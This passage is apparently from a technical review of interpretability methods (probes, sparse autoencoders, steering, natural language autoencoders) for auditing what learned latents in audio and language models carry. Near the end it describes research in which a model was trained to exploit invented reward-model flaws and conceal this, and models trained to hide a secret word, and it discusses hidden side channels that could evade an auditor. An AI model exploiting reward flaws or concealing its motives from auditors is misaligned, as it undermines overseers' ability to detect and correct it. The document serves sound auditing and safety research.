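One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true labels and another on the true labels plus the units' values, then compare how well the two predict the target. In tests on artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates fell as the leakage fell in nearly every setting. A few estimates were negative, though true leakage can't be, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that nothing leaks.

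Information can also leak when the named concepts are of almost no use for the task. Almudévar and colleagues trained an ordinary concept bottleneck to identify the shape of an object in a picture, with named units only for the object's color and size. Color and size have almost nothing to do with shape, and guessing among the four possible shapes would be right 25% of the time. The model was right every time, so its color and size units must also have carried information about shape.

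They then measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about other properties of the picture, beyond what the true concepts could explain. They also tested a remedy, a penalty that pulls each unit toward one fixed value for "present" and another for "absent", which leaves less room for anything else:

| | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in uncertainty about floor and wall color | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
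| Reduction in uncertainty about orientation | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy in identifying the shape | 100% | 100% | 30% |

With the weak penalty, an auditor who checked only floor color, wall color and orientation would have found almost no leakage. But the model still identified every shape, so information about shape must have been leaking. A leakage test covers only the properties someone thinks to include. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, even the strong penalty reduced the average for the unlabeled properties only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

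Auditors can generalize the idea behind the MNIST experiment by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and training the model again. The labels then contain no information about the target, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage or a side channel.

A model can use rounded values without losing accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a classifier that passes only yes-or-no values to its final stage and also learns which concepts tend to occur together. It identified 72% of bird species correctly, compared with 67% to 68% for ordinary concept bottlenecks with soft or rounded values, and Park reports that it does not leak.

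Park's model draws many possible lists of yes-or-no values for each image and averages the resulting predictions, giving more weight to the more probable lists. An auditor who reads a single list therefore doesn't see everything that went into the answer, which also depends on the other lists and their probabilities. Rounding guarantees against hidden information only if the model calculates its output from the same list that the reader sees.

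### The case for tolerating leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. People can rarely name every concept that matters for a task, so a model restricted to named concepts will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, designers should allow a benign form of leakage, which has to satisfy two conditions. First, the extra information *R* should make up for whatever the concepts leave out:

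*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

where *X* is the input. Second, the information about each concept should sit in a separate component that a user can change without disturbing the rest. The paper encourages this with an additional loss, which sets all the concepts to their true values during training and penalises wrong answers.

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones. It identified 73% of species, compared with 48% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts. The named units predicted their concepts about equally well in both models, and correcting them improved the answers. The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights in the final stage. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5.

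This is a good argument for people who want an accurate model they can correct, but it is less convincing for an audit. The gap between 73% and 48% means that the leaky model was right where the restricted one was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Most or all of this improvement must come from information that the 22 labels do not contain. Comparing the five largest weights can't show how much that information matters, because hundreds of smaller weights can have a large combined effect.

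The paper accepts that users can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leaky model, but argues that the same is true of any model with an incomplete set of concepts. It doesn't address a difference that matters to an auditor. A leak-free model with too few concepts describes the bird poorly and is often wrong, but its answers depend only on the listed concepts, so anyone with the list and the final stage can recalculate them. With the leaky model, the same list is compatible with many different answers.

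The paper also leaves some safety concerns unanswered. For example, leaked information may include shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. The paper calls such concerns legitimate but does not try to disprove them, on the grounds that they apply to neural networks in general. But one of the main reasons to audit a model is to find out whether it relies on something it shouldn't.

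The second condition for benign leakage would still help an auditor, because a known side channel is a smaller problem than a leak inside a named unit. If the extra information is in 500 separate units, the auditor knows where to look and can swap those units between inputs or switch them off. For CycleGAN, Chu and colleagues similarly suggest giving the map an extra channel so that the details of the photograph don't have to be hidden in the picture.

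### When can a reader trust the labels to be complete?

Let *L* be the list of labels that the reader sees. The decoder's output is then *S̃* = *D*(*L*, *N*), where *N* stands for everything else that the decoder uses. The list is complete if the output gives someone who already has it no further information about the source *S*:

*I*(*S*; *S̃* | *L*) = 0

This is true if *N* has no connection with the source beyond what is already in *L*. Random noise is harmless, for example, as long as nobody chose it to suit the source. To rule out the hidden routes described so far, a system has to meet three conditions:

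1. The labels are discrete, and the decoder uses exactly the values that the reader sees.
2. The decoder receives nothing else that depends on the source.
3. If the labels arrive in a sentence, the parser extracts them and discards the wording.

A concept layer with soft values fails the first condition if the reader sees "no" while the decoder receives 0.12 or 0.27. Printing the decimals would not solve the problem, because nobody defined the difference between those two values. A named descriptor such as "1,400 hertz" has less of this problem because every digit has a definition, but small differences can still carry information that readers would miss. Discrete labels strictly limit how much information can be carried this way.

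The steps between labels also have to be large enough for a reader to notice. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are discrete, with 256 levels per color, but people can't see a difference of two or three levels. Readers can tell LAC's bins apart because each one has its own word.

The third condition matters because a sentence can mention 47 labels in 47! different orders. The order alone could therefore carry log₂(47!), or about 197 bits, which is more than the 128 bits in the labels themselves. The choice of synonyms and grammar could add more.

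### How far LAC meets the conditions

With only the sentence and the shared vocabulary, LAC meets all three conditions as designed. Its labels come from fixed lists. The verbaliser *V* writes the sentence, and Rossi and Rodolà require the parser *U* to undo this step, so that *U*(*V*(*ℓ*)) = *ℓ* for every list of labels *ℓ*. This equation guarantees that the labels arrive intact. It does not rule out an effect from the wording, but the wording has none because the synthesiser receives only *ℓ*.

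In LAC, the receiver calculates the random seed for the noise from the labels. It puts the labels into a standard order, applies SHA-256 (a public function that turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length) and keeps the first 32 bits. Anyone with the labels can do the same, so the seed adds no information about the source. If the sender could choose the seed, it could easily become a side channel. The sender could try many 32-bit seeds and send the one whose noise was closest to the source. This would add as many as 32 bits to the 128, and a reader would see only a meaningless number.

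Calculating the seed from the labels lets an auditor repeat the synthesis and get the same waveform. A seed taken from the receiver's clock would be equally uninformative, but the auditor could not reproduce the waveform. The receiver uses the same seed for every candidate in its search.

LAC's two optional inputs, a sound's exact length and a song's notes, break the second condition. An auditor can deal with this by reading them too, although checking a musical score takes some skill.

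A less obvious risk is that the receiving agent, a language model, both reads the sentence and writes the program that makes the sound. If it writes or adjusts the program after seeing the sentence, the wording could affect the result, and two copies of the same model might even interpret unusual wording in the same way. The safest arrangement is to finish the program before any sentence arrives and give the sentence only to the parser.

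Auditors can check this by changing something that should not matter, much as Chu and colleagues did with the map. They can reorder the sentence's labels and change its grammar, run the same program again and compare the two waveforms. LAC has no other source of randomness, so the waveforms should match exactly, and any difference means that the wording is affecting the sound.

Even a complete list can be false. A trained sender might learn to use "warm" for violins and "bright" for trumpets, whatever their spectral centroids, because this helped the decoder produce more convincing sounds. All the information would still pass through the labels, but the words would no longer match their glossary definitions. Rossi and Rodolà's agents are not trained for the task, so nothing currently pushes them to do this. Training the sender and receiver together to make the output more like the source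 would create that pressure.

LAC offers a simple defense because its labels come from fixed formulas. An auditor who has the original sound can recompute the labels and compare them with the sender's. No formula measures a concept such as "smiling", so the auditor would need either people to look at the images or a second trained model, which could make its own mistakes.

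## How are learned latents read, and how far can the readings be trusted?

An auditor usually needs a second trained model to read a learned latent. A probe detects a property named in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the latent into parts that people name afterwards. Either method can show that a latent contains information about a property, but the auditor has to change the latent and measure the effect on the output to find out whether the generator uses that information.

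### Predicting a named property

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a codec's latent contains pitch. The engineer runs many recordings through the frozen encoder, measures the pitch of each with an ordinary pitch tracker, and trains a probe to predict the measurement from the latent. Many probes are linear:

probabilities = softmax(*Ax* + *b*)

Here *x* is the latent, and training sets the numbers in *A* and *b*. The softmax function turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the score on new recordings counts.

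A probe's good score sets a lower limit on the information in the latent, by the same calculation as for the odd and even digits. If half the recordings have some property and the probe classifies 90% of new ones correctly, the latent contains at least 0.53 bits about that property. A bad score sets no upper limit, since the probe may be too simple or may have had too few examples, so a failed probe gives an auditor little help in proving that a codec dropped a property. LAC's labels, by contrast, limit what information can pass but don't show what does.

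Even a good score may owe more to the probe than to the latent. If a representation keeps everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes on those. A probe can only learn the random labels by recognising individual words and memorising the answers, so the task shows how much memorising it can do. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

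| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three score equally well on the real labels, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, it is unclear what a probe with low selectivity relied on.

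Another common check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that a probe can decode a lot of information even from random features. The comparison matters for claims about what a model learned in training, but it matters less for checking whether a latent reveals the speaker's identity, because information that passes through an untrained network can still be read.

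Neither check is designed to catch a flaw in the examples. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) probed CosyVoice3, a system that reads text aloud, for laughter, emotion and accent. From the eighth layer on, the probes separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly. But the laughing clips came from one collection of recordings and the neutral clips from another, so a probe could have told them apart by the microphone or background noise. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this. Koriagin and colleagues do point out a similar problem with accents, because the Welsh and New Zealand examples each came from a single speaker.

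A better control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) considered whether its probes might only detect how far along a chain of reasoning a vector came from. One of its controls shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes still outperformed this control. For an accent probe, an engineer could give each speaker a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels.

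### Information that the model ignores

A property can be easy to read from a latent and still have no effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from every vector, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. The rest of the model then predicted words from what was left. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

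| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The model's predictions clearly depended on part of speech but not on where phrases start, at least at this late stage, although the probe found phrase starts easily. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across all six properties tested in the main experiment, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance to the model's predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) supports this finding,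 as its probes detected a property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it.

The same thing happens with sound. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied four models that listen to speech and answer in text. They used recordings with matched or nearly matched words, in which only the intonation distinguished a question from a statement, or only the tone of voice distinguished emotions. For each model, they compared how often it recognised the right category from the transcript alone, from the audio, and from the transcript with a written cue about how the speaker sounded. The share of the possible improvement that the model got from the audio was

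recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

For questions and statements, three of the models recovered 30% to 36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing. Its internal vectors separated questions from statements perfectly, but it answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt contained the written cue. In seven of the 11 usable combinations of model and contrast, the distinction was present inside the model but the answers reflected only part of it.

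The other four combinations had no common cause. In two, the same model lost most of the emotional information in its audio encoder. The third had only a weak internal signal, and in the fourth the model recovered 92%. The internal evidence on intonation was also fairly weak outside DeSTA2.5-Audio, at 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible 1.

These models don't generate sound, but a generator could fail in the same way. A probe might correctly detect vibrato in the latent while the decoder produces a steady note. An auditor who relied on the probe would then wrongly conclude that the output has vibrato.

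### Breaking a latent into parts

A probe can find only the property its designer chose. An SAE starts without any names and rewrites the latent *x* as a combination of entries from a learned dictionary:

*a* = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*)

*x̂* = *Da* + *d*

Each column of *D* is one entry, which is a direction in the space of latents, and *a*ⱼ is the amount of entry *j* in this particular latent. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

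‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*a*ⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt latent, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest amounts. Koriagin and colleagues, for instance, describe each vector of 896 numbers with an average of 50 entries from a dictionary of 16,384. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable thing, because a short list of such entries would be easy to read.

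The entries still need labels, which most researchers now get from another AI model. Koriagin and colleagues found the moments when an entry was most active, gave Gemini (Google's AI model) a one-second clip around each, and asked for a sentence describing what the clips had in common. The labels included "The sound of human laughter" and the consonant /k/. They then had Gemini rate how well new examples fitted each label. A score of 0.5 means the ratings don't separate matching from non-matching examples, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The average was 0.92 for entries that respond to written text, but only 0.65 for entries that respond to sound. Because Gemini both wrote and judged the labels, Koriagin and colleagues warn that its systematic mistakes could have raised both averages.

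The labels also depend on which sounds the labeling model can recognize. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT, two speech models. A captioning model then described the sounds that activated each entry. This model had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so it described an entry for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

Some dictionary entries may reflect one training run rather than the model itself. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on the same vectors from different random starting points and counted how many of the 6,144 entries had a close match in the other run. In HuBERT, the share was 7% in the first layer, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the last. So about half the entries an auditor reads in the last layer might be missing from a second dictionary.

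Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known parts. In the more realistic of their two versions, where some parts were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true parts and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random values. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fitted. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores don't always separate SAEs trained on a real language model from SAEs trained on one with random weights.

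A label that fits is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has found the parts the model uses. But an auditor may not need the SAE to do this, because a label that reliably predicts which new sounds will activate an entry is useful for reading the latent, whatever the entry's role in the model.

Concluding anything from an inactive entry is harder, because one concept usually involves many entries. If the entry labeled "laughter" is inactive, the latent may still contain laughter. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 of the 6,144 entries before a classifier could no longer recognise accents. In CosyVoice3's twentieth layer, all the entries together separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly, but the best single entry scored only 0.70 on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5.

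### Changing a part to see what happens

Steering is the usual way to test whether an entry affects the output. An engineer raises or lowers one entry while the model is running, rebuilds the latent and lets the model finish. Koriagin and colleagues did this with three entries in CosyVoice3, a speech model. Steering one entry raised the probability of laughter, as judged by a separate classifier, from 0.015 to 0.79. Steering another changed whether the voice sounded male or female. Steering the third lengthened an average sentence from about 4 seconds to 10.6 seconds, or shortened it to 2.75 seconds.

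These effects required changing the entries by 50 or 60 times their own scale of activity. The results show that the output responds to such a push, but not that the model normally uses the entries this way. Peng and Nuchged met the same limit when they pushed one model's internal vectors toward "angry". The share of angry recordings it recognised rose from 37% to 100%, but a strong enough push could also make it label recordings from the opposite category as angry. The push made the model more likely to answer "angry" but no better at telling angry recordings from others.

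Steering too strongly can also damage a model's other abilities. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues reduced these false detections from 37% to 11% by steering 100 entries, while the share of words Whisper got wrong in real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength nearly eliminated false detections, but Whisper then got 98.4% of the words wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that steering a small set of entries was enough to control emotion, even though emotional variation involved many.

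### Watching a song take shape

Paek and colleagues used probes and SAEs together to study how a music generator works. They trained SAEs on the latents of two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and on those of the variational autoencoder in DiffRhythm, which generates whole songs from text. Linear probes then predicted three measured properties from the SAE entries. The ranges below cover SAEs with different settings:

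| Property | Bins | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% in all three systems |
| Loudness | 20 | 56–63% in EnCodec, 17–49% in the other two |
| Timbre (spectral centroid) | 20 | 17–46% in all three systems |

Pitch is clearly easy to read. The other two rows are harder to judge because Paek and colleagues report no control task or baseline. Guessing randomly among 20 bins would be right 5% of the time, but if most moments in the recordings fell into a few bins, always choosing the most common one could be right much more often.

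A linear probe can also be used to edit sounds directly. To move a sound toward a certain pitch, the researchers added a multiple of that pitch's row of probe weights to the SAE entries and decoded the result. In a chord encoded with EnCodec, each edit changed the property it targeted and left the other two largely unchanged. They show this on examples and don't give an average for the unwanted changes.

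DiffRhythm starts from random noise and turns it into music over 32 steps. Paek and colleagues applied the SAE and the probes at every step, for 500 prompts, to see when each property approached its final value. If *p*ₜ is the probability that a probe gives to one bin at step *t*, its progress is

|*p*ₜ − *p*₀| / |*p*ₜₑᵣₘ − *p*₀|

where *p*ₜₑᵣₘ is the value at the last step, and the score for a property is the average over its bins. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness came last, and Paek and colleagues describe it as still unresolved at the end. By this formula, though, every property reaches exactly 1 at the last step, so "unresolved" presumably means that loudness was still changing until then.

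The order in which pitch and loudness seem to emerge may partly reflect the probes. The probes were trained on latents of finished recordings, but the latents in the early steps are mostly noise. If the loudness probe is less accurate on noisy latents than the pitch probe, loudness will seem to emerge later even if the model fixes both at the same time. Steering would be a good way to check. If pitch is fixed by step 21, pushing it after that step should have much less effect than pushing it before.

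### Six voice-cloning models

*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of these methods for sound. A voice-cloning model takes a few seconds of someone's speech and generates speech from new text in that voice. The paper covers Qwen3-TTS in most detail, along with CosyVoice2 and two models each from the Fish and Higgs families.

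For each model, they compared three main ways of dividing up the internal vectors: an SAE; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most; and as many random directions as the SAE had entries.

They probed for 76 concepts. Of these, 55 came from programs that measure speech, with each measurement turned into a yes-or-no question. "High pitch", for example, meant the top fifth of recordings. The other 21 came from human labels such as "whispered", "raspy" and "British". To score a probe, they started from F1, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A probe that always answers "yes" still gets some credit, *F*₀, so they rescaled the score:

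normalised F1 = (*F*1 − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

The rescaled score is 0 for always answering "yes" and 1 for a perfect probe. If half the recordings are true cases, *F*₀ is 2/3, so an F1 of 0.8 becomes 0.4.

When the probes could use every direction, PCA and random directions did better than the SAEs on the measured concepts in all six models. In the layer studied most closely, Qwen3-TTS has vectors of 1,024 numbers, and there were 4,096 random directions. If *R* is the table of random directions, any linear probe *w·x* can be rewritten as *v·*(*Rx*) for some *v*, so the random directions lose no information. Their good scores therefore show how much information the latent contains and are weak evidence about the directions themselves.

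(The comparison is also slightly uneven. Diwan and colleagues summarised each SAE entry by its highest value during a recording, and the other directions by their average, which may suit properties such as average pitch better.)

When a probe could use only two directions, the SAEs beat PCA on the human-labelled concepts in all six models, but on the measured concepts they came first only in Qwen3-TTS. Pitch, loudness and gender were easy to predict from two directions, while speaking rate and accent needed many more.

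Diwan and colleagues then steered each of the 55 measured concepts, using the two directions that best separated its true cases from the rest. They generated speech for 100 examples with and without the push, and measured two things:

- **Target change** is the change in the property they meant to change, divided by the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles in ordinary speech. They took the median over the examples, with a plus sign if the change went the right way.
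- **Off-target change** is the size of the change in the properties they meant to preserve, on the same scale and regardless of sign. They took the median over the examples for each property, then the median over the properties.

Suppose average pitch normally ranges from 90 to 240 hertz and a push raises it from 120 to 150. The target change is the 30-hertz rise divided by the 150-hertz range, or 0.2. If the same push changes loudness by a tenth of its normal range, loudness contributes 0.1 to the off-target change.

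The second measure can miss large changes to other properties. It leaves out any property whose correlation with the target is 0.35 or more, because an edit may have to change that property too. And because it is a median, it can stay near zero even if a third of the protected properties change a great deal. Diwan and colleagues also plot the 90th percentile, which would show those changes.

Steering along random directions had almost no effect on the target, even though these directions had done well in the probes. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. Even the best of 4,096 random directions will typically have a cosine of only about 0.12 with the one that matters, so steering along it mostly pushes in other directions. A probe can compensate by combining thousands of random directions, but steering used only two.

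For the SAE entries, too, probing success poorly predicted steering success. Across the 55 concepts, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 in Qwen3-TTS and close to zero in the Fish models. In one layer of Qwen3-TTS, two entries predicted recording length well, but steering them barely changed the length. In a later layer, two entries predicted a high spectral centroid poorly, but steering them raised the centroid.

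Steering worked best for loudness, added noise, pitch, and properties of the spectrum and the voice. It had little effect on accent or emotion. In Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models, steering with SAE entries caused less off-target change than steering with PCA. Steering along the difference between the average vectors for examples labeled "yes" and "no" caused even less. Results varied a lot between models. In one of the Higgs models, steering with SAE entries damaged the speech so badly that some of the measuring programs could not produce a result.

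The SAEs had their clearest advantage when Diwan and colleagues looked for concepts nobody had listed in advance. They took 500 directions of each kind from Qwen3-TTS, gave Gemini five recordings that strongly activated each direction and five that did not, and asked it to label the difference. A label passed only if Gemini could pick out the one unrelated recording among 11 in at least three of five attempts, match new recordings to the label at least 75% of the time, and produce a similar label when it started again.

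| | Unrelated recording found | New recordings matched to label | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE entries | 43% | 63% | 92 of 500 |
| Random directions | 25% | 60% | 17 of 500 |
| PCA directions | 8% | 50% | 1 of 500 |
| Guessing | 9% | 50% | – |

PCA directions were good controls but almost impossible to describe, so here too successful steering was no sign of readability.

Because Gemini both wrote and tested the labels, Diwan and colleagues also asked people to match recordings to labels for 100 of the SAE entries. The listeners were right 64.4% of the time for entries that had passed the automatic tests and 51.0% for entries that had failed, where guessing would give 50%. So the tests pick out better labels, but even with those, people were wrong about more than a third of the recordings, which is a high error rate for anyone checking what a model preserved.

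### What the readings miss and what they add

Most of these readings use named descriptors as their reference. Paek and colleagues trained their probes on the output of a pitch tracker and on formulas for loudness and spectral centroid. Diwan and colleagues used similar programs for their 55 concepts and to measure the effects of steering. If a pitch tracker gets the octave wrong, the probe learns the same mistake. Paek and colleagues' tracker gives only one pitch at a time, but about a third of their audio was four-part choral music, and a quarter was drums, which often have no clear pitch.

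Measurements of off-target change have the same weakness. If a push made a voice sound older and no program on the list measured age, the change might go unnoticed.

Peng and Nuchged found SAE entries in DeSTA2.5-Audio that separated questions from statements into two clear groups. Pitch often rises at the end of a question, so its slope is the obvious measurement to compare with the entries, but the correlation was only about 0.3. The entries must respond to something more complicated, which none of the six descriptors they tried captured well.

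A longer list helps only up to a point. *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations* (Zhang, Thomaz and Lu, 2025) uses a fixed dictionary of the 2,000 most common English tags from a sound library. Its program describes a recording's latent as a weighted combination of a few dozen of these tags. The combination needs no labelling afterwards, and it worked about as well as the original latent for recognising sounds. For beach recordings, the top tags included "splashing" and "children", which suggested that the recordings came from holiday beaches. But if a sound has no tag, the program has to describe it with other tags or leave it out.

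An SAE can find things that nobody listed in advance. Aparin and colleagues found entries for ringing alarms and birdsong, which their recordings' annotations did not include. When Diwan and colleagues extended their search to the rest of the dictionary, 684 entries passed the tests, including some labeled as background music, reverberation, coughs, throat clearing or background laughter. None of LAC's 47 labels describes these, so someone reading a LAC sentence would have no reason to think of them.

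Of the first 92 entries to pass, 72 described types of voice, such as a deep male narrator. Diwan and colleagues suggest that a cloning model may need many entries for voices, but also that Gemini may find voices easier to recognise and describe than other properties, which would bias the search towards them. More than 80% of the dictionary's 4,096 entries have no label that passed.

Once a search like this has found a property, an auditor can often measure it directly. The 55 concepts already included a standard measure of room acoustics, for example, and an engineer could add a detector for background music. Diwan and colleagues suggest using the new entries to investigate whether cloning models copy unwanted music or reverberation from the voice sample. They did not steer those entries, so it isn't yet clear whether the entry for background music helps to put music in the output or only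 detects music in the sample.

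## Can text written from a learned latent serve the auditor instead?

Labels for SAE entries are short, and most entries never get one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole internal vector in a few short paragraphs of English, without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the method. The paper's NLAs describe vectors from language models rather than sound generators, but the auditor's problem is the same, because nobody defined what the numbers in these vectors mean.

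### From a vector to English and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under audit. The verbaliser *V* takes a vector *h*, from one layer of the audited model and one position in the text, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The reconstructor *R* receives only this description and calculates an estimate of the vector. Training minimises the average of

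‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which training makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean vector)

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect.

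A fresh copy of the audited model writes nonsense when it gets a vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, for which they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 after the two trained together.

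The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the verbaliser's earlier writing both help keep the descriptions in English.

The description is a bottleneck for the NLA but not for the audited model, which never receives it and computes its answer from the original vectors. LAC's receiver, by contrast, has only the sentence to work from. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds that even the vector is not a bottleneck, because later layers also use the vectors at earlier positions. An auditor therefore can't use an NLA to determine what could have reached the output, but at best can use it to help find out what did, and why.

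A 500-token description drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could also carry up to 8,300 bits, about 65 times the 128-bit limit of a LAC sentence, but no table assigns those bits to particular properties.

### What auditors have found with NLAs

Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this was connected to the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's own vector. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the vector with the edited reconstruction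 did not change the rhyme in this model.

In another test, a prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit adds new content to the vector and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. On either reading, the test links words in the description to changes in the output.

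NLAs have also led researchers to a discovery they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

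The most direct test of usefulness was an auditing game in which an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive and had to find the common cause of its odd habits. Researchers had invented an academic paper about 52 supposed flaws in reward models (the networks that score a language model's answers during training), such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They put documents about the paper in the model's training text, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

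According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

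This is an improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs helped them find the cause of the odd habits, but not many more of the habits themselves. When agents could search the part of the training text that contained the invented paper, they found it almost immediately and the NLA gave no benefit.

The comparison with SAEs is also complicated because the verbaliser may have supplied the explanation from its own weights instead of from the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text that did not mention the invented paper, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained traces of the paper. If it drew on those traces, an auditor would still have found the cause, but the result would be weaker evidence of what the vector contained.

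Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that the descriptions depend on the vector in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined the vectors for individual words in sums of the form "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". No text had produced the combined vector, so the verbaliser had no passage to summarise. In four language models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word when the vectors came from the words themselves, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. NLAs also recovered the secret word from most of the models that other researchers had trained to conceal one, but did less well than the best existing methods at detecting models trained to give harmful advice.

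The descriptions can make information easier to use as well. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small language model Qwen3-8B about an author's age group or native language, or when a book was written. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own vectors than from the original text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B, so the clues were in the text, but the smaller model could not report them when asked directly.

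### Invented details

A description can also contain false statements. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring positions. They recommend reading for themes and checking important findings by another method.

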